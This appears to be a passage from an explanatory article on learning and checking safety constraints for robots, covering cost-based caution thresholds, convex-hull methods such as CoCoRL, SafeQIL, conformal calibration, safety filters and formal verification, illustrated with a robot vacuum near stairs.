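A tilt of 15 degrees means the same for a bar and a T-shaped object. Chirra and colleagues removed all information about the old robot's body before transferring costs to a four-legged robot, so those costs also fit this pattern.

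Glazier and colleagues learned penalties on one grid and used them as the starting point for learning on 50 new grids, where the colours, obstacles, start and goal were in different places. The learner needed less training and earned more reward than when it learned from scratch. But it also received 50 new demonstrations for each grid, so the test didn't measure how well the old penalties work without new demonstrations.

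The robots in these tests also learned new policies for their new bodies or surroundings. The old constraint only had to specify what was forbidden, and each robot learned during training how to avoid it. An old policy, or a filter with the old braking distance built in, doesn't have this advantage.

In most of these cases, a person decided which quantities the constraint could use. This choice takes knowledge of the problem, and removing too many quantities is as harmful as removing too few. A constraint that uses only the distance to the stairs would be easy to move from the vacuum cleaner to another robot, but it would ignore speed.

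## How cautious should the boundary be, and how can it be checked?

Even after many labels, a learner is unsure about some states, and the designer has to decide how much doubt is enough to forbid one. This depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let c be the cost of a false-unsafe error, such as a strip of floor that stays dirty, and C the cost of a false-safe error, such as a fall down the stairs. If a state is unsafe with probability p, allowing it costs pC on average, and forbidding it costs (1 − p)c. Allowing it is cheaper only if

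p < c / (c + C).

If both errors are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If a fall is as bad as 999 dirty strips, C = 999c and the limit is 0.1%.

The rule also shows how a choice of β in safe exploration weighs the two kinds of error. Suppose a Gaussian process describes the safety margin correctly, and a state's lower bound is exactly zero, so it only just passes. With β = 2, the state has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and using this cutoff amounts to treating a false-safe error as 43 times as bad as a false-unsafe one. With β = 3, the chance is 0.13% and the ratio is about 740. Limiting the chance to 0.1% requires β = 3.09.

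### Small risks are hard to measure

The rule requires a reliable estimate of p, which is hard to get when p is near 0.1%. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 labels for states that look alike to the learner. If the share of such states that are unsafe is at the limit, α = 0.1%, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no unsafe states. If the share is twice the limit, the chance is still 14%. With M labels, the standard error of an estimate near the limit is about 1/√(Mα) times the limit, or 100% of the limit for 1,000 labels and 10% for 100,000.

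Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, address the same problem for simulated samples from a Gaussian process. They ask whether an experiment stays safe along a whole path, for example while a controller changes an engine's speed and fuel pressure. Checking a limit of α takes about 1/α simulated paths, which require computing time but no labels.

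Their shortcut is to measure the middle of the distribution and work out the tail from it. For each simulated path, the program takes the largest relative shortfall, which is how far the margin drops below its expected value, as a fraction of that value. The path is unsafe if the shortfall reaches 1. If m is the median of these largest shortfalls and σ the largest standard deviation of the shortfall at any point, the probability of an unsafe path is at most

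1 − Φ((1 − m)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, this is 0.13%. Estimating a median takes far fewer samples than estimating a tail.

The shortcut relies on the known shape of a Gaussian process. An engineer who has only yes-or-no labels must count rare failures.

### Forbidding false-safe errors on the training data

A designer can also build the asymmetry into the learner. A *support vector machine* fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, and it charges a penalty for each training example on the wrong side of its edge of the gap. Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, set a finite penalty for safe examples and an infinite one for unsafe examples. The program minimises

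½‖w‖² + P₊ · Σξ₊ + P₋ · Σξ₋,

where a smaller ‖w‖ means a wider gap, and the ξ₊ and ξ₋ measure how far each safe and unsafe example lies on the wrong side. With P₋ infinite, every ξ₋ must be zero. The boundary may cut off some safe examples but no unsafe one may end up on the safe side.

Their simulated robot gets its labels from a laser scanner. Each point where a ray hits an obstacle counts as unsafe, and a point a fixed distance back along the same ray counts as safe.

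The guarantee covers only the unsafe training points, not the space between them. With 0.08 degrees between rays, as in the best scanners the researchers mention, neighbouring hits on a wall 10 metres away are about 1.4 cm apart, so few obstacles could go undetected between them. But a scanner that looks for obstacles would return no unsafe points for the vacuum cleaner's loose rug, so the guarantee would not cover it.

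Under the cost rule, an infinite C would give a limit of zero and forbid every state that isn't certainly safe. The support vector machine can still allow new states because its infinite penalty applies only to its training examples.

### The hull of safe demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a more cautious method, CoCoRL, which allows only behaviour whose safety follows from demonstrations known to be safe. Unlike most of the demonstration-based methods described earlier, it doesn't require information about what each demonstrator was trying to achieve.

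CoCoRL describes each policy by a list of expected totals per run, for example the minutes a robot spends near the stairs. (The theory gives later steps less weight, which the example below ignores.) Each unknown constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals. If the robot chooses at random between two safe policies before each run, its weighted sum is an average of theirs, so it also stays within the limit. Any such mixture of safe policies is therefore safe. The mixtures of the safe demonstrations form their *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. This hull is an inner approximation of the true safe set.

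Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner has recorded three ways of cleaning, A, B and C. The true rule, which the learner doesn't have, is that three times the minutes near the stairs plus four times the minutes on wet tiles must not exceed 38.

| Policy | Minutes near the stairs | Minutes on wet tiles | Weighted sum | CoCoRL's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded | 2 | 2 | 14 | allows it |
| B, recorded | 10 | 2 | 38 | allows it |
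| C, recorded | 2 | 8 | 38 | allows it |
| D, new | 6 | 5 | 38 | allows it, as a half-and-half mixture of B and C |
| E, new | 8 | 6 | 48 | forbids it, correctly |
| F, new | 0 | 0 | 0 | forbids it, although it is safe |

The hull is the triangle between A, B and C. Policy F avoids both hazards completely, but it lies outside the triangle. An owner would allow it at once, because less time near the stairs can't be more dangerous. CoCoRL doesn't assume this.

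Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For every policy outside the hull, there are constraints under which each demonstration would be the best safe behaviour for some goal, but that policy would be unsafe. The guarantee also depends on every demonstration being safe. If a careless owner had recorded policy E, the hull would include E and everything between E and the other three.

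CoCoRL averages the totals from runs, not the positions within them. A robot that passes the rug on the left in half its runs and on the right in the other half never touches it, even though averaging its positions would give a route straight across the rug.

Too few demonstrations make the hull too small, but not unsafe. If both goals and constraints are weighted sums of the same d totals, and each demonstrator behaves perfectly for their own goal, the demonstrations lie at the corners of the true safe set. With n constraints, there can be on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋ corners, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. Lindner and colleagues prove how many demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance that CoCoRL loses no reward on a new goal of the same kind. For ten constraints, and leaving out constants in the number of corners, their bound gives:

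| Totals d | Corners | Demonstrations that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,060 |
| 4 | 100 | 15,200 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 198,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 29 million |

These are worst-case numbers. In a simulated driving test at a four-way intersection, about 200 demonstrations were enough to achieve high reward. The researchers compared CoCoRL with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from the demonstrations, and with an idealised imitator that picks the best of the demonstrated policies.

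| Test | CoCoRL | Inverse reinforcement learning | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks and traffic | safe | often unsafe | higher reward than CoCoRL |
| Demonstrations of left and right turns, then driving straight on | safe | many more violations | much lower reward |
| Demonstrations among defensive drivers, then aggressive ones | safe | often unsafe | unsafe |

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, because crashes also lowered the reward, but it ignored speed limits and distances to other cars when these conflicted with the goal. CoCoRL could cope with the aggressive drivers because crashes and speeds mean the same thing in any traffic, and the car optimised a new policy for the new traffic. This is consistent with the successful transfers described earlier. However, the demonstrations were synthetic and all obeyed the constraints.

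### What caution costs

With few demonstrations, the program that optimised the car's policy sometimes found no policy inside the hull. The car then stood still before the intersection. This was safe in the simulation but earned no reward.

A filter can greatly reduce reward even when it has plenty of data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) tested a latent safety filter on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, using only camera images. The filter cut the number of goals the car reached in 1,000 steps from 5.9 to 1.2, and the filter's own safe policy was in control for 435 steps. Seo and colleagues' most cautious filter also left many runs of the block task unfinished.

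The cost rule as stated also assumes that forbidding an action leads to something harmless. For a moving machine, this may be false, since the fallback can fail too. If the fallback causes the same harm with probability q, the limit rises to

p < (c + qC) / (c + C).

With C = 999c and q = 1%, this threshold is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. A constraint set at 0.1% would reject an action with a 0.5% risk and switch to a fallback with a 1% risk. If a constraint forbids every available action, the machine still has to do something, so the designer needs to rank the actions as well as set a boundary.

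An owner might also switch off a constraint that keeps stopping the robot, and the constraint would then prevent no falls. The simulations described here didn't include owners, so they can't show how often this would happen.

### When violations can be undone

If the robot only bumps into a chair leg, a false-safe error may be just nine times as bad as leaving a strip dirty. The limit is then 10%, and a permissive boundary is better. The violations also help to correct the constraint, as in Chirra and colleagues' trials.

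Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, a method that trades safety against reward in this way. They object to methods that score a whole run by multiplying the safety scores of its steps. If each of 1,000 steps scores 0.999, the run scores only 0.37, and a single doubtful step can bring the product close to zero.

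SafeQIL judges each state separately. A network estimates the probability φ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The agent's reward for a step is then

φ · r + (1 − φ) · ln φ,

where r is the task's reward. For r = 1, this is 0.89 if φ is 0.9, 0.15 if φ is 0.5, and −1.97 if φ is 0.1. The agent can therefore pass through a doubtful state if it soon gets back to familiar ones. To keep unfamiliar states from looking too attractive, the training also penalises any long-term value higher than that of the closest demonstrated state.

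Papadopoulos and Vouros trained each method on 40 human demonstrations per task. The table gives the average reward and average violation cost per run. VICRL is an existing method that learns an explicit constraint.

| Task | SafeQIL: reward, cost | VICRL: reward, cost | No constraint: reward, cost | Human: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 | 11.4, 0 |
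| Circle within limits | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push a box | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 | 7.5, 0 |

On the button task, SafeQIL earned 10.3 more reward than VICRL but caused 35.5 more cost. That trade is worthwhile only if one unit of cost matters less than 0.29 units of reward. On the box task, SafeQIL earned 8.4 more reward and caused only 1.4 more cost, which is worthwhile if one unit of cost matters less than about 6 units of reward.

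These results only weakly support a permissive boundary. SafeQIL's reward was negative on both tasks where VICRL failed, so neither method did well on them. The human demonstrators had no violations and got more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, so on those tasks the agent gave up safety without matching a careful person's reward. The cost on the button task also varied greatly between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 73 around a mean of 70.

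### Testing without a failure

The simplest way to check that the finished constraint meets the designer's chosen limit is to label randomly chosen cases that it allows. If 2,995 such cases are labelled and none is unsafe, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ used earlier gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of allowed cases are unsafe. The same conclusion requires about 4,740 cases in total if one is unsafe, and about 6,290 if two are.

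To pass reliably, a constraint needs a true failure rate far below the limit. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the test with 2,995 cases still finds a failure 78% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate must be about 0.0017%, nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

The cases must also be new. If engineers repair the constraint after a failure and test it again on the same cases, a pass shows only that they fixed those cases. Even with fresh cases, if they test ten bad constraints, each with a true rate of exactly 0.1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

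The conclusion applies only to the distribution the cases were drawn from. For it to apply to the vacuum cleaner in use, the cases must come from the homes it will work in and the policy it will use there. Three thousand pictures from one flat without a rug give no evidence about rugs, and 3,000 consecutive frames from a single run amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent cases.

### Calibrating the threshold

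An engineer can use labelled cases to set a constraint's threshold instead of testing a fixed constraint. *Conformal prediction* is a way to do this with any learned score. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it for a robot that may spill a bottle, calibrating the threshold on unsafe runs. A fallback controller takes over when the score crosses the threshold.

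Suppose the vacuum cleaner's constraint gives every case a safety score, and the engineer has 99 cases labelled unsafe that weren't used in training. The engineer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and allows only new cases that score above the 95th. If a new unsafe case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order. Only five of those places are above the 95th score, so the constraint has a 5% chance of wrongly allowing the case. This is true however poor the score is, but a poor score makes the constraint forbid more safe cases.

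The 5% is the share of unsafe cases that the constraint allows. This differs from the share used in the cost rule, which is the fraction of allowed cases that are unsafe. If 2% of all cases are unsafe, and the constraint allows 5% of those and 90% of the safe ones, about 0.11% of the allowed cases are unsafe.

Reducing the first share to 0.1% requires at least 999 unsafe calibration cases, because the new case must have 1,000 possible ranks among them. If 2% of randomly drawn cases are unsafe, finding 999 unsafe ones means labelling about 50,000 cases.

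The 5% guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 99 cases, about one set in forty gives a threshold that lets through more than 10% of unsafe cases. Setting the threshold at the 98th score instead of the 95th gives 95% confidence that it lets through no more than 5%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) extends such high-confidence guarantees to a growing calibration set, so that they hold at every point in time.

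### Calibration during safe optimisation

SafeOpt needs a correct smoothness assumption to avoid every violation. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops that assumption and allows a chosen share of trials to be unsafe. Its method, Safe-BOCP, adjusts β after every trial using a running score that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one. A higher score gives a larger β. Once the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the learner may use only its known safe starting points.

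In a run of 50 trials with a violation target of 30%, the score starts at zero. The researchers' settings raise it by 1.45 after a violation and lower it by 0.55 after a safe trial. If the first trial is a violation, the score rises to 1.45 and β becomes infinite. β then falls to 1.6 after one safe trial, 0.45 after two and zero after three, so the learner explores boldly again. If the run starts with safe trials instead, the score drops below zero, and a later violation may leave β finite. Without measurement noise, the share of violations over the whole run can't exceed the target, whatever the margin function.

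Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated experiments in which the Gaussian process assumed the wrong smoothness. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for a significant part of the run, while Safe-BOCP's stayed below 30% throughout. Safe-BOCP also reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. SafeOpt had no violations when it had the right smoothness and a large enough norm.

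A target of 30% may be acceptable for film recommendations, which the researchers also tested, but not for a robot near stairs. With a target of 0.1% and 100 trials, even one violation would exceed the target, and avoiding all violations again requires assumptions about the margin.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) combines this kind of calibration with recorded data from an existing policy, the standard of care. If each part has an error rate of 5%, the combined limit on violations is 9.75%. The recorded data support the guarantee only for new cases that also come from the existing policy.

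### When the calibration cases no longer match

The argument about equally likely places requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Huriot and colleagues point out that the states along a robot's run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Setting the threshold can also break exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a new safety margin changes the controller's behaviour, which changes the distribution of the scores used to choose the margin.

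A change in the surroundings has the same effect. Suppose the engineer calibrated the threshold on a dry floor, and the robot now works on a damp one. Half of the unsafe cases are now between 30 and 60 cm from the stairs. These cases were safe on the dry floor, so they have high scores and the constraint allows them all. The constraint still catches 95% of the other half, but only 47.5% of unsafe cases overall.

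One repair gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) does this for rules learned from labelled trajectories. Weighting helps if the mix of cases has changed but their labels have not. On the damp floor the labels have changed, unless the record of each state includes how damp the floor is. Even then, weighting can help only if the calibration set includes some damp cases.

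In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on unlabelled new cases, using a classifier's predictions as labels. In image recognition tests, this recovered some of the reliability lost when the new cases differed from the original ones, but made the answers less specific. Their guarantee weakens as the classifier's errors and the size of this shift grow.

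Huriot and colleagues' filter, ACoFi, adjusts its safety margin while the robot is running. It predicts how safe the next step will be and compares the prediction with its estimate one step later. If its predictions have been too optimistic, it requires a larger margin before letting the task policy continue. Over T steps, the share of predictions that are too high by more than the current allowance approaches a chosen rate α. With the researchers' settings of α = 20% and a learning rate of 0.05, and with the filter starting at that α, the share is within 17 percentage points of α after 100 steps and within 1.7 after 1,000.

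ACoFi was tested on a simulated car with random variation in speed and steering that was absent in training. The table shows the number of violations per run, where each run lasted about 600 steps.

| Dynamics | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In the task with goals and obstacles, the strictest version of ACoFi had 20 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 140 for the fixed threshold, but the number of goals reached also fell from 1.2 to 0.8. A violation here means that the learned safety value was too low, not that the car hit anything. If that value is wrongly high somewhere, the filter lets the car go there, and this isn't counted as a violation. ACoFi also learns from errors only after they happen, so this learning can't prevent a fall caused by the first error.

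### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests can miss a small error, while *formal verification* covers every state in a region. It requires formulas for how the system moves and for the safe set. A program then tries to prove that the learned constraint is correct throughout the region, or to find a *counterexample*, a state where it is wrong.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's learned constraint allows braking from 28 cm, but the formula gives a braking distance of 30 cm. The program first checks the whole range from 20 to 40 cm and can't determine whether it contains a false-safe error, so it splits the range in half. Braking is safe everywhere between 30 and 40 cm, so that half contains no such error. The program has to split the other half again, and it eventually finds that the constraint allows braking from 29 cm, where the robot would fall.

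*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural-network barrier functions. The proof must show that the system can stay safe from every state with a positive barrier value. The program divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalent in higher dimensions. For each triangle, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slopes and the system's motion. If the bounds are too loose to give a proof or a counterexample, it splits the triangle at its longest edge and tries again.

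The program verified all six test problems completely. It took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two of them, while an established solver needed about 11 and 30 minutes. It took 25 and 145 seconds on two more, and the solver ran out of time on both. The slowest problem took 36 minutes and involved more than three million regions, although its network was no larger than those in the fastest two. The researchers used an ordinary desktop computer with an older graphics card.

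Counterexamples are also useful training data. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) alternates between training a barrier and verifying it. For the vacuum cleaner, the engineer would add 29 cm to the training data as an unsafe example and retrain. Each counterexample is a false-safe error that the formula labels without a person's help.

Verification works only if the formulas are correct. If the formula for the safe set leaves out the rug, the program will prove that braking on the rug is safe. Verification is best suited to finding doomed states when the failure set is known. It can't replace people's labels when nobody can write the failure set down, as with the bag of sweets.

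It is easier to do without the formula for the motion. The method in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) needs only a simulator if the system is *monotone*. In a monotone traffic network, for example, adding cars to one road never reduces the number of cars on any road later. The unsafe set must have a matching property. In the traffic network, adding cars to an unsafe state must never make it safe.

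Under these conditions, simulating the extreme corners of a group of states can be enough to classify every state in the group. The vacuum cleaner's states have a similar order, because if it can brake safely from 32 cm at 0.6 metres per second, it can also do so from any greater distance at any lower speed. Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with such an unsafe set is safe exactly when a monotone barrier certificate exists, so it is enough to search among monotone certificates. Under mild assumptions about how the method divides up the states, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. By comparison, a grid with two values per variable would have about 10³⁰¹ points for 1,000 variables.

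The method certified oscillator networks with up to 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where earlier methods ran out of memory or didn't converge. This exception to the growth with dimension described earlier depends entirely on the order. The order wouldn't hold with the rug, because braking from 125 cm is unsafe even though braking from 60 cm is safe. Non-monotone systems can be embedded in larger monotone ones, but someone has to construct the embedding.

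### Choosing which cases to test

When there is no formula or ordered simulator, a tester can still choose the test cases instead of drawing them all at random. This is called *active testing*. The tester labels more cases where errors seem likely, then weights the results so that these cases don't count too heavily.

Suppose a constraint allows 100,000 recorded cases, of which 100 are unsafe. The 1,000 cases closest to the learned boundary contain 90 of the unsafe ones, and the other 99,000 contain 10. The tester can afford 1,000 labels:

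| Labels | Unsafe cases found, on average | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drawn at random | 1 | 0.10 percentage points |
| 500 near the boundary and 500 elsewhere | 45 | 0.05 percentage points |

In the second design, 9% of the labelled cases near the boundary are unsafe on average. Cases near the boundary make up only 1% of all cases, so the tester multiplies the 9% by 1% and adds the corresponding result for the rest. Without this weighting, the constraint would look far worse than it is. The design halves the standard error, which would take about four times as many labels with random sampling. The engineers can also use the 45 failures to see what to repair.

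Active testing saves far fewer labels when the aim is to show that failures are rare. The 500 labels away from the boundary will probably include no unsafe case, but on their own they support only the claim that less than 0.6% of that group is unsafe. The group makes up 99% of all cases, so showing that the overall rate is below 0.1% still takes about 3,000 labels from it. A rug the learner has never encountered would be in this group, because nothing would have placed the learned boundary near it.
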